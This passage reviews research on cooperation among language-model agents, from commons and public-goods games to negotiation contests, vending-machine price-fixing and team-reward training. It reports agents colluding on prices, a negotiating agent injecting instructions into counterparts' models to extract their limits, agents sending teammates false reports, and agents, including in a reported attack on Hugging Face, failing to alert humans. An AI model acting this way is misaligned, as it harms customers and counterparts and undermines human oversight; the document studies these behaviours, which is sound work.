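Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. They found that agents did much better when the prompt included a sentence asking them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes this sentence as a warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The agents therefore received both a moral argument and the result of the calculation, and either could have helped them. Talking also helped,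 reducing overuse by 21%.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, which could be chance, but the average harvest fell by almost half, from 66 to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a lot at first and cut back after the others talked to it.

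All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their survival rates are a poor guide to current agents. Researchers still use the simulation, and some now use it to study the rules that a group adopts. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, examines self-government in a GovSim commons.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public-goods game similar to the earlier one with the common pot. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven agents in one group, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes (1.6/7), so it loses about 15 by giving all 20. But if all seven give everything, each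 receives 32 tokens instead of keeping 20.

Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. Members of one group had no way to respond to free-riders, while members of the other could use 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
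|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation and may even impair it. The o1 results fit that conclusion, but the o3-mini results fit it less well, because the average contribution rose as the model reasoned more. The evidence is thin either way, since o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini played only one run each. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something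 else in their training could explain part of the difference between them and the other models.

The agents' explanations suggest why a better reasoner might give less. Although the prompt set no goal, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama-3.3-70B wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". It was right about the project, but an agent that gives 20 tokens gets back less than 5, so its own payoff rises only if the others respond. Llama did mention that they might reward it. Some of the older models' generosity may therefore come from a mistake that a more careful model wouldn't make.

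Like the fines in the earlier game, sanctions could have made contributing worthwhile for a selfish agent. One punishment token from each of the other six members would cost a free-rider 18 tokens, more than the 15 it saved. Rewards can create the same incentive, but the six members would have to give a contributor three tokens each. If everyone contributes and rewards everyone else equally, these payments cancel out. The experiment was based on one with human players, who punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished.

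Threatening punishment is cheaper, but each token spent on punishing reduces the group's total earnings by four tokens. With o3-mini at medium effort, every agent joined the group with sanctions and contributed more than 5 tokens. Yet they earned an average of 41.5 tokens per round, barely above the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment used up more than half of what they gained by contributing.

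### Does cooperation spread?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether cooperation grows when successful agents pass on advice. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another gains more than the donor lost. The experiment ran for ten generations. After each generation, the most successful half survived and gave advice to new agents, which then wrote their own strategies.

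Selection of this kind doesn't automatically favour generosity. Suppose every agent donates once and receives once, and a gift of 5 becomes 10 for the recipient. An agent that gives gains 5 overall. An agent that gives nothing gains 10, so it is sure to survive and advise the next generation. Generosity can spread only if donors find out which agents have been stingy and refuse to give to them.

According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose over the generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and didn't reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives approximate cooperation rates of 80 to 90% throughout for Claude, 70% at the start and lower later for GPT, and often below 60% for Gemini. The two summaries differ on whether Claude's agents became more cooperative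 or were cooperative from the beginning.

Selection may not have caused the changes. If a model tends to write a slightly more generous strategy each time it receives advice, generosity will grow even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a neutral condition without selection.

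Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, also studied populations, using strategies that language models wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. How well a written strategy does depends on how common the other strategies are. Take the earlier payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 5 and 0), and suppose that a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Over ten rounds, the average scores are

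tit-for-tat: 30p + 9(1 − p)

always defect: 14p + 10(1 − p).

Tit-for-tat does better once p exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If games last only three rounds, that threshold rises to a third of the population, and in single-round games tit-for-tat never does better. The same written strategies can therefore produce a cooperative or an uncooperative population, depending on how long the games last and how many conditional cooperators there are at the start.

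### Warmth in a negotiation contest

In bargaining, both sides usually gain from an agreement, but each wants the larger share. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, the agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent met every other one in both roles. The contest comprised 180,098 negotiations. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the results' publication in PNAS in June 2026.

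The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and advocating for one's own interests. An agent could be both warm and dominant, and neither rating measured how much it conceded.

Warm agents earned more for themselves because they reached more deals, even though the terms of those deals were slightly worse for them. In the rental negotiations, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with about 226 more points for the agent on average, but with about 90 fewer among negotiations that ended in a deal. Roughly a third of the negotiations in the final ended without a deal, and an agent without a contract received only 500 of a possible 3,500 points.

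An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A cold agent closes 60% of its negotiations at 2,000 points each and gets 500 points from each of the rest, for an average of 1,400. A warm agent accepts 1,900 points per deal but closes 75% of its negotiations. If it also gets 500 points from each of the rest, it averages 1,550, so even a purely selfish designer would choose it.

The other side also benefits from avoiding an impasse. In both contract negotiations, estimates of the two sides' combined points suggest that the counterpart gained at least as much from an agent's warmth as the agent did. But when the two sides reached a deal, warmth made no significant difference to their combined points, so the contest doesn't show that warm agents were better at finding terms that suited both sides.

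In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT Sloan article by Walsh, the researchers say that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse and that aggressive ones more often ended in an impasse. The published estimates support the first claim better than the second. Warmth significantly raised the chance of a deal in all four negotiations, while dominance had no significant effect on that chance in any of them. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal. But agents that were both dominant and warm had no clear disadvantage, and dominance brought a better price in the chair negotiation. The "ruthless" agents probably did worse because they lacked warmth, as their transcripts contained fewer questions, less thanks and less positive language.

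Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round. The average agent from the 157 people who competed in both rounds became less warm and more dominant.

The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations prepared carefully and hid its reasoning from the other side. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the contest, but those ratings are weak evidence that it treated them fairly. They came from AI agents and hardly varied among negotiations that ended in a deal, so they mostly reflect whether the two sides reached one.

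Another agent tricked its counterparts into revealing their private limits by inserting instructions that their language model followed. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for satisfaction.

Warmth explained at most about 1% of the variation in points in the contract negotiations. The entrants also chose how warm to make their agents, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will tolerate cold treatment.

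### Sellers that fix prices

Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending machine business to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which the agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, an agent is scored only on its final bank balance.

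Three models competed in a round in July 2026, each under a human pseudonym. They all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

The agreement was a social dilemma for the sellers. Suppose customers buy 240 bottles a day at about $2.15 (the sales figures here are invented) and always go to the cheapest machine. If all three sellers keep the agreement, each sells 80 bottles and makes a profit of $52. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 240 and makes about $154, while the other two make nothing. If the others respond and the price falls to $1.60, customers buy 300 bottles, but each seller makes only $10.

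Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times gives Opus 5 a balance of $11,182, but that appears to be its average in the solo version. Vending Times also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts don't show the rate at which each agent broke agreements, because an agent that makes more agreements has more chances to break them. One round also doesn't show that breaking agreements made an agent more money.

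In five earlier Arena runs, which Andon Labs describes in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Before one proposal, Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant".

Customers were better off when the sellers broke their promises. In the invented example, the three sellers make a combined $156 a day at $2.15 and $30 at $1.60, so the agreement raises their profit by $126. Customers pay $132 more for the 240 bottles they still buy, and another 60 go unsold because they are too expensive, so customers lose more than the sellers gain. But if social welfare is the sum of the players' returns, as in the contests, the customers don't count, and the price-fixing agreement looks like successful cooperation.

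In a similar case, an Arena test of Claude Opus 4.6, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A benchmark can avoid rewarding price coordination by including customers' gains and losses in the total. A measure based only on teammates' returns would make the problem worse, because it would credit an agent for every dollar its fellow sellers made from the higher price.

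### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that would change a person's behaviour too.

| Experiment | Goal in the instructions | Repetition | Response to a defector | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation | Up to 12 months | Talking | Copies |
| Public-goods game | None | 15 rounds, with names reshuffled | Punishment, in one of the two groups | Copies |
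| Negotiation contest | Whatever the entrant wrote | None | Refusing a deal | Same model, other instructions |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Profit | A simulated year | Cutting prices | Other models |

The goal an agent is given probably matters most. In GovSim, the greedy newcomer ran on the same model, GPT-4o, as the four agents whose lake it joined. If an agent pursues its own profit because its instructions tell it to, its behaviour is no evidence of what it would do without them. We can learn more by comparing models under the same instruction. An instruction to make a profit leaves open whether to fix prices or break promises, so each model has to set its own limits, and GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 set different ones.

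A prompt that states no goal can still influence how agents play. The public-goods prompt told agents that they were in "a public goods game", and the textbook answer for a selfish player in that game is to give nothing. Agents whose contributions declined cited this kind of game theory 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did. They may have treated the game as an exam question. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tried a version told as a story with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and both models behaved much as before. A more direct test would run the same game with the same model under three prompts: one telling it to maximise its own payoff, one telling it to maximise the group's total, and one giving no goal.

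Repetition encourages cooperation only if agents can respond to what a particular partner did. The public-goods game lasted 15 rounds, but agents received new names in every round, so they couldn't return a favour or build a reputation. In the negotiation contest, agents had no memory of earlier meetings, so a ruthless agent risked only the current deal. Vaccaro and colleagues expect warmth might matter more, or differently, among agents that remember one another.

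The available punishments also differ in whom they hurt. In the public-goods game, a member could fine only the free-rider. In the Arena, a seller that responds to a price cut by lowering its own price also takes customers from any competitors that kept the agreement, so one broken promise can easily start a price war.

GovSim and the public-goods game grouped each model with copies of itself. Llama-3.3-70B's average of 18.7 tokens came from all-Llama groups, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep giving to partners that gave nothing.

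## Can language models be trained to work for the team?

Prompts and bonuses changed how the agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment shared information, but did not change the language models themselves. Two projects from 2026, s³ by Jha and colleagues and Avalon-M1 by Zarov and colleagues, train the models instead. In each project, copies of one model work as a team, and all of them receive a reward for the team's result, without any estimate of how much each member contributed.

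### One score for the whole team

An s³ team has no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and learns about its teammates' work only from the messages they choose to send. The team succeeds if at least one member finds the right answer. Its reward is

R = S(1 − 0.25u),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and u is the share of its token allowance that the team used. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Failed teams pay nothing for their tokens, because a charge would reward them for giving up early.

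Eight teams attempt each training problem separately. The algorithm then compares each team's reward with the average for all eight:

A = (R − average R) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. The result, A, is the team's advantage. If it is positive, training makes everything the team's members wrote more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. An agent learns only from its own words, not from the messages it received.

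Suppose only four teams take part and there is no penalty for using tokens. If the teams score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. In the first team, the agent that found the answer and a teammate that did nothing both get +1.

Comparing enough teams corrects this, as it does for the idle members of winning teams described earlier. If teams with an idle member lose more often, idling gets a negative advantage on average.

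When every team wins, their rewards differ only because of how many tokens they used. Suppose four winning teams use 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their allowance. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, which gives advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. These differences in advantage are as large as those between winning and losing in the earlier example, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. An agent whose help isn't needed now raises the team's reward by staying quiet, which isn't free-riding because its teammates benefit too.

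Jha and colleagues considered two other team scores. Adding up the agents' individual successes would have given larger teams higher scores just for being larger. Averaging them would have encouraged every agent to solve the problem alone and then argue for its answer.

### Agents that stop sharing

In the simpler of the two s³ tasks, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, and the team has to list all four in ascending order. Sorting the numbers is easy, even for the small 0.6-billion-parameter model used here. The difficulty is that every agent has to send its number, and at least one has to wait until it has read everyone else's.

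Training with the team reward raised success on new problems from 1.6% to 93.2%. The table compares this with other training methods and also covers the second task, a maze search.

| Training method | Sorting numbers | Searching a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Own reward only | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Team reward, no messages | impossible | 70.3% |
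| Four agents trained alone | impossible | 80.2% |

In the sorting task, agents began to free-ride when each was rewarded only for its own correct list. An agent's number is useful only to its teammates, so the agent gets no reward for sending it. As training went on, more agents read their teammates' messages before sending anything, and many never sent anything. Late in training, agents that stayed silent gave a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. But the silent agents' teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams attempting the same problem.

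The team reward had the opposite effect. Early in training, 53% of failed teams had a member that never sent a message. In the second half of training, that share fell to 13% with the team reward and rose to 74% with individual rewards. By the end, about 80% of the teams trained on the team reward had settled on an efficient routine in which each agent sends its number to everyone exactly once.

Jha and colleagues compare the agents' silence to free-riding in a public-goods game, but sending a short message takes little effort, so the task is closer to the one Yadav and colleagues studied, where agents could help at no loss to themselves. The training method may have slightly penalized helping. With individual rewards, it compared each agent's reward with the average for all 32 agents that attempted the same problem, including the agent's teammates. If an agent's message turns a teammate's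 wrong list into a correct one, that average rises by up to 1/32, and the sender's advantage falls. Comparing agents only with members of other teams would remove this penalty.

The agents' written reasoning gives little sign that they planned to free-ride. Late in training with individual rewards, silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. Interruptions seem to explain part of the silence. When news of a teammate's message interrupted an agent's first turn, 54% of agents never sent anything, compared with 16% otherwise. An agent that forgot to send its number lost no reward, so training with individual rewards did not correct the lapse.

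The agents' routine drew partly on an example in their prompt, in which an agent sends everyone the number forty-two. Forty-two accounted for a quarter of the numbers that agents misreported. The agents still had to learn to use the example reliably, and agents trained by other methods saw the same prompt.

The routine also worked in larger teams than the ones used in training. With eight agents, teams trained on the team reward succeeded more than twenty times as often as teams trained by imitation. With twelve, their success rate was 18 percentage points higher, and with sixteen, every method did badly. Larger teams need more reliable communication. If each number reaches a particular agent with probability 0.95, that agent gets all the others' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four (0.95³), but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen (0.95¹⁵).

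### Searching a maze together

The maze has 391 rooms and one exit, behind one of 27 possible final rooms. All four agents start in the same place, each in its own copy of the maze, and the first to reach the exit wins for the team. Any agent could succeed alone, but a full search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than its token allowance permits. Agents can save time by telling one another which branches they are exploring and which are empty.

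Here individual rewards worked as well as the team reward. Jha and colleagues expected this, because reports from teammates help an agent find the exit itself. That explains why an agent would read messages but not why it would send them. The episode ends when anyone reaches the exit, so at most one member of a team earns an individual reward, and an agent that sends a helpful report may let a teammate get there first.

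A more likely explanation is that the agents had already learned to send messages. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues had trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model to imitate scripted explorers that announced their branches and reported dead ends. The 200 updates of reinforcement learning that followed may have been too few to undo that training.

The demonstrations also account for most of the teams' success. Teams trained on them found the exit 84.9% of the time before any reinforcement learning, which then added less than 5 percentage points. Teams trained on the team reward without demonstrations found the exit 13.5% of the time, about as often as four agents trained alone (15.1%).

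Messages clearly helped, but the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Teams trained without messages did 19 points worse than teams with them. But the teams without messages also did worse than agents trained alone, because their members tended to start down the same branch, so four agents trained alone are a fairer comparison. The team reward gave a 9-point lead over them, which was not statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7 points and significant. With eight or more, it disappeared, because that many independent searches nearly always find the exit.

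Some agents also misled their teammates by reporting that a branch was empty after seeing half of it or less. Teams in which an agent had read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. With training, the share of teams affected fell only from 12% to 10%, which could be chance. Training may have had little effect partly because, when a team wins despite a false report, the report receives the same positive advantage as everything else the team wrote.

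Jha and colleagues ran each training method only once, so some of the smaller differences between methods may not hold up.

### An organisation that hires its own members

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. One agent acts as chief executive. It plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, whose roles it writes. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far. They share files and a message board, and, unlike s³ agents, they can read everything their teammates have done.

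The model trained in 147 environments, ranging from rebuilding software in another programming language to managing investments. An organisation's reward is the total its members earn before time runs out. The algorithm compares 16 attempts at each task and, as in s³, gives every member the same advantage.

The time limit encourages the model to learn teamwork. Suppose a task has ten parts, each of which takes one hour and earns one point. In five hours, a single agent earns 5 points. Two agents that spend the first hour agreeing on a plan earn 4 points each, for a total of 8. If the limit were ten hours, both the single agent and the team would earn all 10 points, so training would not favour the team. Zarov and colleagues began with a limit of two hours and raised it to just over five.

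They also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the model could have hired a large team whether or not its members were useful. A team could also get a good result while some of its members did very little.

The way organisations worked changed considerably during training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as team leads rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of organisations in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Specialists' written reasoning offered or planned help for a teammate in 10% of teams at the start and nearly 60% near the end, though these figures don't measure whether the help was useful.

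Some of this structure came from the researchers, who supplied the role of chief executive and first trained the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2.

### More agents or better teamwork?

The trained organisation did better than a single Avalon agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. The gains were largest on work that can be divided. On JobBench, a test of professional tasks, the score rose from 21.4% to 37.0%. On a test of mathematical proofs, it rose from 23.8% to 39.0% with eight specialists, though organisations with two reached 43.7%. On two of the three programming benchmarks, organisations with eight specialists did worse than a single agent.

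But an organisation also usually writes four to eight times as much text as a single agent. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much as the organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had been ahead. In another comparison, eight agents worked separately and a copy of the model chose the best answer. On average, this group scored within a percentage point of the organisation.

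The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. These times are calculated and leave out delays caused by busy servers.

Zarov and colleagues did not train a single-agent model on the same environments with the same computing power, so it is unclear how much the team reward itself contributed. Practice with the organisation's software may have been important, since two other models that had no such practice scored lower on average as organisations than as single agents.

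Other recent comparisons disagree about whether teams do more than save time. In a September 2026 study by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, described in the online publication Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. Only the team completed one of the tasks. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress, but the study covered too few examples to show how general the advantage is.

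Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI also describes, support the view that teams mainly save time. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the company's models sometimes train alongside other agents, where they have tools for sending messages and are encouraged to achieve objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown credited the improvement in working together mainly to more general and powerful models. It is unclear from Understanding AI's report of his remarks whether each agent receives the team's reward or its own.

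Brown also played down the role of teamwork in OpenAI's best-known success with many agents. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" methods. He added that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because it would have been so expensive.

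A year earlier, in an October 2025 talk, Brown had warned against expecting too much from self-play. According to *Lecture 06* (2025), a set of notes on the talk, people base their intuitions about self-play too much on games like Go and chess. Those are games of pure conflict, where a better copy of an agent is a more demanding opponent. In a team task, a copy is a partner that shares the agent's habits, and practising with it can produce the private conventions that failed in Hanabi.

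### Credit for individual members

Most other methods for training teams of language models, including several described by Zarov and colleagues, are more selective about what they train or reward. Kimi K2.5's developers trained only the agent that plans the work and left the workers unchanged, because they found joint training unstable and had trouble telling which agent deserved credit. Other methods calculate a separate advantage for each agent or each turn. One estimates what the team would have achieved without a particular agent, which is the idea behind difference rewards.

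Removing agents one at a time exposes an idle member, but it can also deny credit to useful ones. If two agents independently find the answer, the team still wins when either one is removed, so neither receives credit, even though the team would have lost with both removed. The calculation can also be slow, since an organisation with nine members could need nine extra runs of several hours each, unless another model estimates the results.

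MAPoRL, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains language models to work together through discussion. Zarov and colleagues cite it as evidence that models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately. That comparison concerns partners who have trained together, so it doesn't test how well a model works with an unfamiliar partner.

In s³ and Avalon-M1, an agent's own success is part of the reward. Without that part, an agent in the sorting task would be rewarded only when a teammate gives the correct list. It would have a good reason to send its number but no reason to write a correct list itself. If all four agents had this objective, they might share all their numbers and still fail. With individual rewards, they have a reason to write the list but not to share. The team reward gives them a reason to do both, although an agent has little reason to write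 its own list once it can rely on a teammate to do it.

### Learning when to ignore a teammate

The false reports in the maze show that a good teammate also has to judge what others tell it. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) train agents to use good suggestions and resist bad ones.

One of their tasks uses four cards, which show U, S, 8 and 9. The agents have to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over the U, which might have an odd number on its back, and the 9, which might have a vowel. A partner may suggest turning over the 8 as well, but the 8 can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number.

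The training objective has three parts:

task reward − λ₁ × (difference from a reference model) − λ₂ × (difference from the agent's own behaviour when told to ignore its partner).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. For the last part, the software adds a statement to the prompt that the partner's suggestion will definitely not help, and measures how much this changes the probability of the agent's answer. The penalty grows with this change, which is large if the agent accepts the suggestion only because it came from a partner and should be small if the agent has checked the suggestion itself.

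An agent could also avoid this penalty by ignoring its partner completely. Only the task reward gives it a reason to listen, so the penalty can't be too strong. In the card task, a penalty weight of 0.2 worked best of those Nath and Krishnaswamy describe. With 0.01, agents were worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and with 1.0, they gave up too much of the task reward.

The trained agents reached an accuracy of 0.88 on the card task, compared with 0.81 for agents trained with ordinary PPO. They scored 14.1 on a task about deducing the weights of coloured blocks, compared with 9.6 for the best alternative method. That score combines how many facts the group agreed on with how many were correct.

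Nath and Krishnaswamy call these agents partner-aware, but they reward them for success at the task, not for the partner's benefit. A group rewarded for agreeing can earn points even when its answer is wrong. Nath and Krishnaswamy left agreement out of the training reward because early trials suggested that rewarding it often made agents less accurate.

The evidence on new partners is limited. The suggestions in the tests always came from GPT-4o with the same instructions, and GPT-4o had also produced the training conversations. Nath and Krishnaswamy leave tests with other models and with people to future work.

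### The same teammates in new games

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether Avalon's training on a shared reward carried over to situations outside that training. They took versions of the model from different stages of its 200 training steps and had groups of copies play cooperation games.

In a public-goods game without punishment, the copies' cooperation fluctuated. They contributed 49% of their points at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, then recovered to about half by the end. When they could punish free-riders, they contributed 94 to 97% at every stage.

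In a Stag Hunt, the risky option succeeded only if at least six of eight agents chose it, while the safe option always gave 4 points. The share choosing the risky option fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed points, but they did not become more openly selfish. One agent noted that only four others had taken the risk in the previous round and concluded that a sixth was unlikely to join.

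Another game divided the agents into two teams. At training step 50, they spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. That share fell to about 2% midway through training and ended at 10 to 12%. But the agents kept many of the tokens they stopped spending on harm, and never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

The most severe test required two members of an eight-person crew to leave, and almost certainly die, so that the other six would have enough air. Enough agents did leave in all 270 runs up to step 190. In 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, but most of those chosen refused to go, nobody took their place, and the air ran out.

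These results come from a single training run, and the comparisons start at step 50, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour the team reward caused. But the results show that a model can become better at working in an organisation without becoming more willing to take risks or give up points for others. In Avalon's training, every member received the same advantage, so an agent had no separate reward to give up.

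The results also don't show how the model would behave with unfamiliar partners, because the copies played with one another. The s³ tests varied team size but also used only copies. Jha and colleagues cite earlier evidence that practice in many different environments produces cooperative habits that carry over to new partners. Avalon had that kind of practice, so replacing one of its specialists with a different model would be a useful test.

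### Helping teammates and reporting to people

While Avalon agents offered one another more help, they became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three invented situations, with 30 runs at each of ten stages of training.

In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did in any of the 300 runs. At step 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7% of runs. In another, the agents always refused when other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, but the share of runs in which an agent told the people in charge fell from 77% to zero.

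The results in the third situation were less clear. At least 99% of agents refused to sign a false safety report at every stage. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, returned to 68% and ended at 53%.

The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. They also cite a study in which single agents reported less often when tasks were more complex or the agents had other options, so teamwork may not be the cause. To test the reward explanation directly, researchers could train one version of the model with rewards for justified reports and another without them.

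A real incident raised a similar concern in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI reports that the agents organised themselves into teams and that some made sacrifices for the group. According to Zarov and colleagues, who cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR, none of the agents alerted a human. The incident shows that agents can be loyal to one another without being loyal to the people they are supposed to serve, though it doesn't show that team training caused this behaviour. A measure of teammates' returns would count such loyalty as cooperation, as it would with the sellers that fixed prices.
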